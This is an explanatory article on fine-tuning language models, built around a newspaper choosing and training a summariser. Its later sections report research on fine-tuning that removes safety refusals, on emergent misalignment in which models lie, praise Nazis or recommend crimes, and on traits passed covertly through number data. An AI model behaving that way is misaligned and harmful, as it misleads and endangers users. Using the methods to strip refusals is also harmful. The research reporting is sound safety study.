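Here $\theta_0^{D}$ is the checkpoint, $\theta^{d}$ holds a small number $d$ of adjustable values, and $P$ is a fixed random projection that spreads them over all the parameters. Each value shifts the whole network in its own random direction, and when all the values are zero, the model is the unchanged checkpoint. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest $d$ that achieves 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning gets 85% of answers right, the target is 76.5%.

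Adjusting just 322 values was enough to fine-tune the large version of RoBERTa, which has hundreds of millions of parameters, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. When some of those values controlled how strongly each layer changed, 207 were enough. The training set for this task has only about 3,700 examples. The directions in which the model could change were random and had nothing to do with the task. If a few hundred such directions lead to a decent solution, there must be many decent solutions close to the checkpoint.

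Pre-training appears to reduce the number of values that must be adjusted to fine-tune a model for a task. Aghajanyan and colleagues retrained the smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured this number, called the intrinsic dimension, for six tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell steadily during pre-training, even though the training data never included data from those tasks. Across a range of published models, including BART, larger models tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions.

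This would also help to explain why a few examples suffice, since a small dataset can determine a few hundred numbers more easily than hundreds of millions. Checkpoints with a lower intrinsic dimension scored better on unseen examples, but they had also had more pre-training, so the lower dimension may not have caused the better scores. The 90% target is also lenient, because a model that guesses on a yes-or-no question is already right about half the time. The experiments covered only classification. A summariser chooses every token from tens of thousands, so it may need to adjust many more numbers than a model that answers yes or no.

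### Checkpoints that didn't help

With a random encoder, a GPT-2 decoder scored 86.5 on DiscoFuse, slightly below a model that started entirely from random weights. This surprised Rothe and colleagues, who expected GPT-2 to make a good decoder because it was pre-trained to predict the next token. They suspected poor training settings and searched for better ones, which raised the score to 87.7. That is above the fully random model's score, but that model didn't get the same search, so the two are roughly even on this dataset.

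In translation into German, the GPT-2 decoder clearly did worse than one that started from random numbers, scoring 19.6 against 26.0. The checkpoint had an English vocabulary and had trained mainly on English text, and further training on translations did not make up for this. In translation from German to English, where the output language suited GPT-2, it still scored lower than the random start, with 23.2 against 29.1.

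Even with a BERT encoder, a GPT-2 decoder did worse than a random decoder on fusion, on translation in both directions and on all three summarising datasets. Rothe and colleagues think the combination fails because the model must handle two vocabularies. RoBERTa uses the same vocabulary as GPT-2, and the two together gave the best fusion score of any 12-layer model. But on XSum the same pair scored 19.9, eleven points below the random start, so the vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps a decoder that has learned to write without a source needs a lot of training before it makes use of one. That would fit the pair's good result on the headline task, which has nearly four million examples.

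Despite these results, GPT-type models can summarise well, as their later success shows. The GPT-2 checkpoint in these tests had about 125 million parameters, and most of the failures involved attaching it to a separate encoder. For the newspaper's engineer, a checkpoint is worth having when its language, vocabulary and design match the job, and the surest way to find out is to fine-tune it on a sample and compare the results.

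### When training from scratch still makes sense

If no available checkpoint fits, pre-training a new one may be worthwhile. For example, the public multilingual BERT already worked for translation between English and German, but a custom checkpoint built for those two languages added half a point when translating into German and 0.8 when translating into English.

According to *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, a 2026 guide for political scientists, the first hours of fine-tuning bring large gains, further pre-training of an existing checkpoint on text from the field brings smaller ones, and pre-training from scratch adds even less at a far higher cost. The guide's experiments concern the classification of conflict events. By its account, fine-tuning should do well on political news, which resembles ordinary web text, while the case for specialised pre-training is stronger for archival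 manuscripts or non-English statutes.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* makes the strongest recent argument on the other side. DatologyAI's researchers took 300 million tokens each of symbolic music, chemistry text and mathematical proofs. They mixed this material into pre-training as up to 5% of the tokens, so the model saw it up to 33 times, and then fine-tuned on it as usual. Other models saw it only during fine-tuning. Early exposure lowered the final loss by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. These reductions are small, but for music a model without early exposure needed 1.75 times as much pre-training to reach the same result. On proofs, a one-billion-parameter model with early exposure outperformed a three-billion-parameter model without it.

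They say this is because fine-tuning on a small set soon leads to memorising. In their runs, the loss on unseen examples began to rise after about five passes. When the same examples are mixed into general text, the model can see them many more times before that happens.

DatologyAI has a commercial interest in developers who pre-train their own models, and its experiment didn't test the option most of them would consider, which is fine-tuning a downloadable checkpoint. Many of those checkpoints have seen trillions of tokens, while the experiment's ordinary models had seen 200 billion. The researchers estimate that their small specialised model must process about a trillion tokens before it saves enough compute to offset its extra training, compared with fine-tuning the larger model. If an article and its summary together take 1,000 tokens, the newspaper would need to summarise a billion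 articles to reach that point.

Whether it is better to start from a checkpoint is still an open question in some fields. For technical writing about software, *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) compares the same model designs trained from their official checkpoints and from random weights. Specialised pre-training is less necessary for news than for most subjects, because news is already a large part of what general models train on. The choice of pre-training text still matters somewhat. PEGASUS scored 47.2 on XSum after pre-training on news and similar articles, and 45.2 after pre-training on general web pages, but the web pages gave the better result on a set of how-to instructions.

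Some reasons for training from scratch are unrelated to scores. A publisher in a copyright dispute may want to prove that its summariser never trained on a competitor's articles, and it can't prove that from a file of parameters. It usually can't repeat the training to check either, since 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code, according to Stanford HAI. Pre-training only on text that the publisher owns or has licensed would provide the proof, but the collection would be much smaller and the model probably weaker. A cheaper option is to start from a checkpoint whose training text is public, such as one of the original OLMo models, which were trained on Dolma. The publisher could then search that text for the competitor's articles before fine-tuning.

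## What a fine-tuning example changes in the model

After the newspaper chooses a checkpoint, its engineer runs a program that goes through the purchased article-summary pairs and adjusts the model's parameters after each small batch. The calculation for a single word is short enough to do by hand, but its effect on the rest of the model is much harder to predict.

### One step on one word

As in pre-training, the loss is the negative sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives to the target tokens, which are now the tokens of the bought summary. At each position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To lower the loss, the program uses the gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as each score rises. The gradient for each score is the token's predicted probability minus its target, which is 1 for the token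 at that position in the bought summary and 0 for every other token.

Suppose the summary so far is "The minister presented a" and only three words can come next: the favourable "bold", the neutral "new" and the critical "risky". The bought summary has "bold". The program takes one step of size 1, subtracting the gradient from the scores.

| Word | Score | Probability | Target | Gradient | New score | New probability |
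|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bold | 0 | 0.21 | 1 | −0.79 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| new | 1 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| risky | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | −0.21 | 0.18 |

A second such step raises the probability of "bold" to 0.68, a smaller increase than the first because the gradient shrinks as the prediction approaches the target. If the checkpoint had already given "bold" a probability of 0.99, the step would have changed almost nothing. Most words in a news summary are easy to predict from the article, so the pairs mainly affect the model where they differ from what it would have written. Those differences include the house style the newspaper paid for and any slant in the seller's choice of adjectives.

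### Why other articles are affected

In practice, the program can't change the scores directly. It changes parameters, and the same parameters produce the scores for every article.

The effect is easiest to see in the last layer of the network. Suppose the earlier layers have turned the article and the summary so far into a list of numbers $h$, and the score for "bold" is $w \cdot h$, which is found by multiplying each number by the matching weight in a list $w$ and adding the results. A training step of size 1 adds $0.79h$ to $w$. This raises the score for "bold" on another article, with numbers $h'$, by $0.79(h \cdot h')$. If $h \cdot h = 1$, the original article gets exactly the change in the table. If $h \cdot h' = 0.5$ and the second article started from the same scores, its probability for "bold" goes from 0.21 to 0.34, although the model never trained on that article.

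Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, work this out for the whole network. After a small step of size $\eta$ on a training example $(x_u, y_u)$, the log-probabilities $\log \pi(y \mid x_o)$ of the possible outputs $y$ for another input $x_o$ change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x_o) \approx -\eta \, A(x_o) \, K(x_o, x_u) \, G(x_u, y_u)$$

$G$ is the gradient from the table, and $A$ depends only on the model's current predictions for $x_o$. $K$ measures how much the scores for the two inputs depend on the same parameters in the same way. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, a training step on a picture of a 4 raises the probability of "4" for other pictures of a 4 and for pictures of a 9, which look similar. The predictions for pictures that look very different hardly change. Ren and Sutherland suggest that a similar effect explains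 one kind of false statement by language models, where a model answers one question with facts from the training answer to another. A summariser could likewise state facts about one minister that it learned about another in a similar post.

The similarity in $K$ is a property of the network, and it needn't match what a reader would call similar. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, fine-tuned a language model on individual examples and checked how its other outputs changed. The model violated reasonable expectations, such as that an example should have less influence on texts further from it in meaning, and that the changes should be logically consistent. So an editor who reads every bought pair still can't tell which other articles the pairs will affect. In some experiments, the effects have reached subjects far from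 the training data.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. It needs a lot of memory for large models, because the program stores a gradient and running averages for each parameter along with the parameter itself. LoRA leaves each original matrix $W$ fixed and trains two much thinner matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds to $W$:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

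The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the scale. BART's attention matrices are 1,024 by 1,024, so full fine-tuning adjusts 1,048,576 numbers in each. At rank 8, $B$ is 1,024 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 1,024, so together they have 16,384 numbers, or 1.6% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. Each row of $A$ computes one weighted sum of the inputs, and the matching column of $B$ adds one pattern to the outputs. Rank 8 therefore limits the change to eight such patterns, but doesn't limit their strength.

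LoRA is based on the hypothesis that the useful changes in fine-tuning have a low rank. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) notes that this fits the earlier evidence of low intrinsic dimension. LoRA also saves some computation, because the program never has to calculate a change for the full matrix. For the matrix above, a training pass takes about 68% as much computation as in full fine-tuning.

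The trained $B$ and $A$ matrices form a separate file called an adapter. A server can hold one copy of the checkpoint and switch between many adapters, so the company that runs the newspaper's summariser could serve other clients from the same copy. Deleting the adapter restores the original model. But anyone who installs a stranger's adapter on a checkpoint they trust should treat the result as a new model, since a file of a few megabytes can change everything the model writes.

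For years it was unclear whether LoRA works as well as full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning in the original experiments on GPT-3, but scored 1.96 points lower on average in a comparison on more than 100 tasks with a T5 model. Some early reports of equal results used the same data to choose the best checkpoint and to report its score, which inflates the score. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on programming and mathematics, using either about 100,000 prompt-answer pairs or 20 billion tokens of plain text. With a Llama 2 model of 7 billion parameters, adapters of rank 16 and 64 fell short of full fine-tuning on both kinds of data, and rank 256 caught up only on the prompt-answer pairs.

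*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) explains much of this disagreement. The lab compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, tuning the step size separately for each. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning did, as long as the adapters covered all the layers. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse, even with the same number of trainable parameters. LoRA also needed steps about ten times larger, so an engineer who reuses the step size from full fine-tuning will underestimate LoRA. It learned more slowly when the dataset held more information than the adapter could store, and in some cases it was less tolerant of large batches.

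By the lab's figures, a text dataset contains at most about one bit of new information per token, and a network can store about two bits per parameter. If the newspaper buys 2,000 pairs whose summaries average 80 tokens, the model has at most about 160,000 bits to learn. Rank-8 adapters on BART's 144 attention matrices alone would have 2.4 million parameters, enough to store almost 30 times that. Reinforcement learning needs even less capacity, because each answer the model generates gets only one score. In one of the lab's maths runs, which it estimates supplied 320,000 bits, a rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters did as well as full fine-tuning.

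For supervised fine-tuning, the lab measured loss rather than the quality of generated text, so an engineer should still compare the summaries themselves. Later tests support the main result. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* found equal performance with little data on a Qwen3 model of 4 billion parameters. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) found no measurable difference on image models. Single runs at first suggested that LoRA keeps up only in larger models, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers repeated each run with three random seeds. A newspaper that tries each method only once could easily mistake random variation for a difference between the methods.

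### Teaching or selecting

Such small adapters may seem to show that fine-tuning teaches a model nothing new. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a version of this idea called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment, the later training that turns it into an assistant, only teaches it which formats to use with people.

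If that is right, a few good examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit and wrote most of the rest. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated the fine-tuned model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a version of the same model trained on 52,000 examples. In tests with a smaller model, better and more varied examples improved the answers, but adding more examples of the same kind did little.

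In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of fine-tuning token by token. They had the chat version of a Llama 2 model answer 1,000 prompts. At each position, they gave the base model the preceding text and checked how it ranked the chat model's token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed most were words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", while most of the factual content was the same. Base models also gave good answers without fine-tuning when the prompt contained instructions and three well-written examples.

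These percentages understate the change. The base model always continued the chat model's text, so an early word that set the direction of the whole answer counted as only one difference. In a 60-token summary, the remaining 8% would be about five tokens, and changing one of them can turn a "new" plan into a "bold" one.

Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, examined the internals of networks they had fine-tuned on artificial tasks with known rules. Fine-tuning rarely altered the abilities from pre-training. It usually added a minimal change on top, a "wrapper", that made an ability seem to have disappeared or changed. When they fine-tuned the model again on a task where the hidden ability was useful, the ability came back within a few steps. They warn that a developer can unintentionally remove a model's safety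 training in the same way by fine-tuning it on something unrelated.

The main objection is that style and ability don't improve at the same rate. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on datasets of increasing size. About 100 examples fixed most formatting errors, but reasoning errors kept falling as they added thousands more. They also trained one model on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems. On a maths test, the LIMA model got 14.7% right and the maths model 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the same answers side by side, it rated the LIMA model's better in 84.4% of cases. This weakens LIMA's evidence, which came from people and GPT-4 comparing answers the same way.

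It doesn't prove that the maths examples taught the model maths, though. They may have brought out an ability that the LIMA examples left unused. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to settle the matter by measuring how much information the adaptation takes. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at a score $\delta$, given a model with parameters $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score with the model's help:

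$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

The program may contain a prompt, an adapter or a compressed set of training examples, so the three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis can be compared. In this form, the hypothesis is that many tasks need only a short program when a pre-trained model is available, but would need a very long one without it.

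They found that very short programs could produce large gains. The pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school maths problems. With a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model reached 72.2%. A slightly shorter program raised a smaller Olmo model's BLEU score for translation into French from 22.6 to 34.4. The highest scores required much larger programs. Instruction following needed a little over a megabyte, and one model's maths score levelled off only at about 6 gigabytes. This accounts for both sides of the dispute, since a little data can improve a model a lot and more data still helps.

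No one can compute the true minimum, so these lengths are upper limits, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't say how short a program must be to count as superficial. But they make a strong case that the information needed to adapt a model is tiny compared with what went into pre-training. That isn't reassuring for the newspaper, because a checkpoint trained on web text can already write favourable, neutral and critical accounts of a minister. To introduce a slant, the seller's pairs only have to make one of these accounts more likely.

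### What the model forgets

Training on a new task can also make a model worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets under supervised fine-tuning and under reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions or using software tools, then tested it on unrelated abilities, including common sense, general knowledge, following instructions and programming. As supervised fine-tuning improved the model's results on the new task, it substantially weakened the old abilities, whereas reinforcement learning reached similar results on the new task and left the old abilities almost unchanged.

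The best predictor of forgetting they found was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y) \log \frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two models give the same probabilities. In the example with the minister's plan, it is 0.17 after one step. Shenfeld and colleagues averaged it over inputs from the new task, so an engineer can measure it without knowing which old abilities are at risk. In a small image network, the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the parameters had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

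Reinforcement learning keeps this divergence small because the model trains on its own answers. An article has many acceptable summaries, and if training rewards the ones the model already tends to write, its probabilities don't have to change much. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards somebody else's wording, however far that is from its own. To check this explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues tried a version of reinforcement learning that reinforced correct answers without penalising wrong ones, and it preserved old abilities about as well as the standard version. In the image network, supervised training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when they chose the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions. The choice of training answers therefore matters more than the method.

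Other groups have found the same difference. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports it for several model families, and finds that smaller training steps reduce forgetting in supervised fine-tuning but leave the model short of the target score. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an exception that fits the explanation. Training on worked answers from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model, whose own answers were presumably more like the large model's. The smaller Qwen model even beat the models trained by reinforcement learning on a test of difficult science questions.

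*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) provides an apparent counterexample to the explanation, but not a strong one. The reinforcement-learning model kept more of its old abilities than the supervised model, even though it diverged more from the original. But the researchers measured divergence on the old tasks instead of the new one, started reinforcement learning from the supervised model rather than the original checkpoint, and tested only one 3-billion-parameter model.

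They also identified which attention heads (the parallel attention comparisons in each layer) each model relied on for chemistry questions. The original model used 297 heads, about half of the total. The supervised model still used 52% of these, and the reinforcement-learning model 68%. A random set of heads as large as the supervised model's would include 46% of the original ones, so 52% is close to chance. Either supervised fine-tuning reorganised the network far more than the wrapper in Jain's experiments suggests, or the method for finding the heads is unreliable.

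If the newspaper uses BART, it may not care that its summariser gets worse at answering questions. Forgetting is a bigger problem with a chat model, which could lose its ability to follow the editors' instructions. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows, in a simplified mathematical model, that entirely correct examples can still damage earlier abilities when training also fits their style. Mixing in examples of the old tasks should help. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) finds, also in a simplified model, that supervised training on new data alone eventually drives the old behaviour to zero, while including old data preserves the old behaviour in a proportion equal to the old data's share of the mix.

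The newspaper could also have the model write several summaries of each article, let its editors approve the good ones, train on those and repeat. *RL's Razor* suggests that this would cause less forgetting than training on the seller's summaries. Reviewing the summaries would take a lot of the editors' time, but it would let them choose the wording that the model learns from.

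## Narrow fine-tuning data with broad effects

If the training pairs the newspaper bought call every plan "bold", the editors can expect the word to appear in summaries of other articles. Other effects are much harder to predict from the examples. Chat models have lost some of their safety training after fine-tuning on harmless instructions, and have given malicious answers after fine-tuning on faulty code. One wrote as if it were the 19th century after training on bird names, and others developed a preference for an animal after training on lists of numbers. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

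### Lost refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as help with fraud. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested whether models still refuse after ordinary fine-tuning. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 for one pass on Alpaca or Dolly, two widely used sets of instructions with helpful answers. Before and after this fine-tuning, they gave the models 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 rated the harm in each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers rated 5.

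| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt, which Qi and colleagues kept the same before and after training. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally increased the damage. Adding 1,000 examples of safe behaviour to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5's rate to 22.1%, still four times what it was before fine-tuning. Deliberately harmful data did far more damage. Ten such examples raised GPT-3.5's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%.

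Those models are now old, and evidence on newer ones is mixed. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on school maths problems substantially weakened safety in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, both released in 2024. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that harmless training data raised the success rate of harmful requests from below 10% to as much as 87% in three models that take sound as input, although the researchers had filtered the data in a way that ordinary users would not. The models could still detect harmful requests but no longer refused them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that leads from a harmful request to a refusal.

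In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models, including the recent Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, on harmful datasets and on harmless versions of the same data. The harmless versions caused almost no increase in bad behaviour, even in tests that included requests for dangerous content. The researchers used LoRA with small steps, and the harmless versions contained good answers to the same prompts as the harmful ones, which may have helped to preserve safe behaviour. Damage from harmless data is therefore avoidable, but an engineer can't assume that it won't happen.

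BART was not trained to refuse requests, so fine-tuning cannot remove that behaviour. If the newspaper instead fine-tuned a chat model and let readers ask it questions, the engineer would need to retest its refusals after every round of training.

### Bad code and bad advice

Emergent misalignment is a different problem. A model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer gives harmful answers to harmless questions about other subjects, but it may still refuse harmful requests. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) produced emergent misalignment in a Qwen model and saw no strong effect on a standard test of harmful requests.

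Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in January 2026. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the three datasets from the original experiment. In the main one, users ask for Python code and the answers contain security flaws that the users didn't request and aren't warned about. After training on 6,000 such examples, GPT-4o praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. One control dataset had secure code in answer to the same requests. The other had the same insecure code, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned on the standard questions. The second control is more informative because only the requests differed from the main dataset.

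The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen model specialised in code, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's researchers reproduced it in GPT-4o and showed that it isn't specific to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on wrong answers from any field caused more misalignment than insecure code did, and training on correct answers caused none. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder to notice when skimming the data, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

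A few mistakes in a dataset didn't produce this effect. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when 25% of the health answers were wrong, while insecure code had to make up 75% of its dataset to cause misalignment. Human-written data produced broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. So the newspaper's pairs are unlikely to cause broad misalignment if competent people wrote them.

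Fine-tuning on answers that are neither harmful nor wrong can also cause misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the model became misaligned to some degree. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect.

### Old bird names

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported an experiment with data that was merely out of date. Each example asked for the name of a bird, and the answer was one of 208 obsolete names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) recounts that after fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-4.1 took on a broad 19th-century persona, answering even unrelated questions in the manner of that period.

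The effect was much weaker in open-weight models. Clarke and colleagues asked fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (4 billion) ten general questions, and another model judged whether the answers sounded as if they came from the 19th century. After training on 600 examples with old names, at most 10% did. After training on 5,000 examples, at most 4.9% did, whether the names were all old or all names from the same book that are still in use. (Mixing the two kinds of names made the effect much stronger.) The original result may therefore depend on something about GPT-4.1, such as its size or how OpenAI fine-tunes it.

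A fact-checker would find nothing harmful in those 208 answers. None of these experiments tested newspaper archives, but a newspaper that fine-tuned a chat model on its own archive's summaries might face a milder version of the same risk, because decades-old summaries also contain many signs of their period.

### Traits that pass through numbers

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data that has no visible connection with it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the design. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. A program discards every response that contains anything but numbers. A "student" model trains on the rest, without the system prompt, and the researchers then ask it for its favourite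 animal. Some students name cats far more often than they did before training.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same parameters, which makes sense if the trait is not in the meaning of the numbers. The system prompt slightly changes which digits the teacher chooses. When training adjusts the student to match those digits, shared parameters can carry the change over to its answers about animals, but in a network with different parameters the same adjustment would have other side effects. Nief and colleagues cite other researchers' evidence that such digits matter. Those researchers removed the effect by excluding from training the tokens on which the teacher's and student's predictions differed.

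Their own experiments show that the effect is fragile. A Qwen2.5 model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals before training, and in 50.4% after training with a rank-32 adapter on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves. The figure was only 1.0% at rank 2 and 10.3% at rank 512, and full fine-tuning transmitted no preference. The 50.4% was measured with Qwen's usual system prompt, which was also used in training. With no system prompt, the same student mentioned wolves in 12.9% of its answers. Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

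Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. This fairly describes their results on small open-weight models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes GPT-4.1 for customers, so the explanation may not cover that model, where the effect is most reliable. Even if the problem occurs only with LoRA, it could still affect the many people who use LoRA.

The newspaper faces little risk if it uses BART and the seller wrote the summaries with a chat model, because the two models have different starting parameters. If both use the same Qwen checkpoint, a slant in the seller's model could in principle pass to the newspaper's model through summaries of football matches. Removing every political article from the training pairs wouldn't reliably prevent this.

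### Why the effects spread

OpenAI attributes emergent misalignment to a harmful persona that the model already learned in pre-training. Pre-training text includes the speech of villains, cheats and bad advisers, and a model has to learn to imitate these characters to predict what they say. Fine-tuning on bad answers can lower the loss by strengthening such a persona, which then affects answers on every subject.

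Wang and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the numbers inside a model into many features, of which only a few are active at once. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and selected the 1,000 that had increased most. They then added each feature to the original model, or subtracted it from the misaligned ones, and checked how the answers changed. Ten features had a strong effect in both directions. The strongest was most active on the speech of morally questionable characters in web text. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced the misalignment in fine-tuned models. Its activity increased even when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the test questions did not yet show any misalignment.

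If the explanation is right, other models should have similar features, and these should come from pre-training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found them in four open-weight models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by adding a single feature. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This is good evidence that persona features can cause misalignment, but it doesn't prove that fine-tuning works only through them, because several different features had similar effects.

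Another explanation is that a general solution may be simpler to learn. A model can fit the insecure-code examples by learning to put flaws in Python code or by learning to give harmful answers in general. Training may arrive at the general solution because it needs a smaller change to the network. Wang and colleagues found some support for this when they produced misalignment with reinforcement learning, using only one score per answer. Because so little information was enough, they suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify".

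If simplicity matters, a very small adapter should be enough to cause emergent misalignment, and other researchers have produced it with rank-1 LoRA. Examples that contradict the general solution should also push the model towards a narrower one. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, of which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they changed the road trip in a question about boredom to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The safe recipes apparently ruled out the simplest solution, and the model learned the next simplest, which was to give harmful answers when the subject was fish or the sea.

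The two explanations are compatible, since a persona that already exists in the network would be simple to strengthen. They also make the bird-name result less odd, because "write like a 19th-century author" is a short description of 208 old names. Subliminal learning probably needs a different explanation. Nief and colleagues reproduced most of the effect by switching on the adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, so the effect looks more like an accidental link between tokens than a persona.

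Betley and colleagues proposed that the broad effects depend on the intention implied by the data. If so, training on insecure code should do no harm when the user in the data has asked for such code, and the results from the teaching dataset were consistent with this on the standard questions. The proposal explains the recorder solos less well, because they imply no bad intention, unless training on unpopular tastes also makes the model more contrary in general.

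*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead treats the effect as an erosion of the model's safety training. If so, a model without safety training should show little of the effect. But Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Erosion may explain lost refusals, but it can't fully explain the misalignment. Domingues and colleagues regard the cause as unsettled, partly because researchers have tested each explanation with different models, data and training methods.

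### How often it happens

Most answers from emergently misaligned models are still acceptable. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), which compares LoRA with full fine-tuning in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, describes the misalignment as "low in rate" but broad in content. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models fine-tuned on insecure code, the dataset that started this research, and found an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight standard questions. Yet the same models gave more discriminatory answers in other tests, so the low rate partly reflects the choice of questions.

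To get a fuller picture, Domingues and colleagues used 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour and left out any item on the subject of the training data. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards, they measured the shift as

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise from 20% to 60% is half of the largest possible rise, so the shift is 0.5. The table shows the average shift over 13 harmful datasets.

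| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 |
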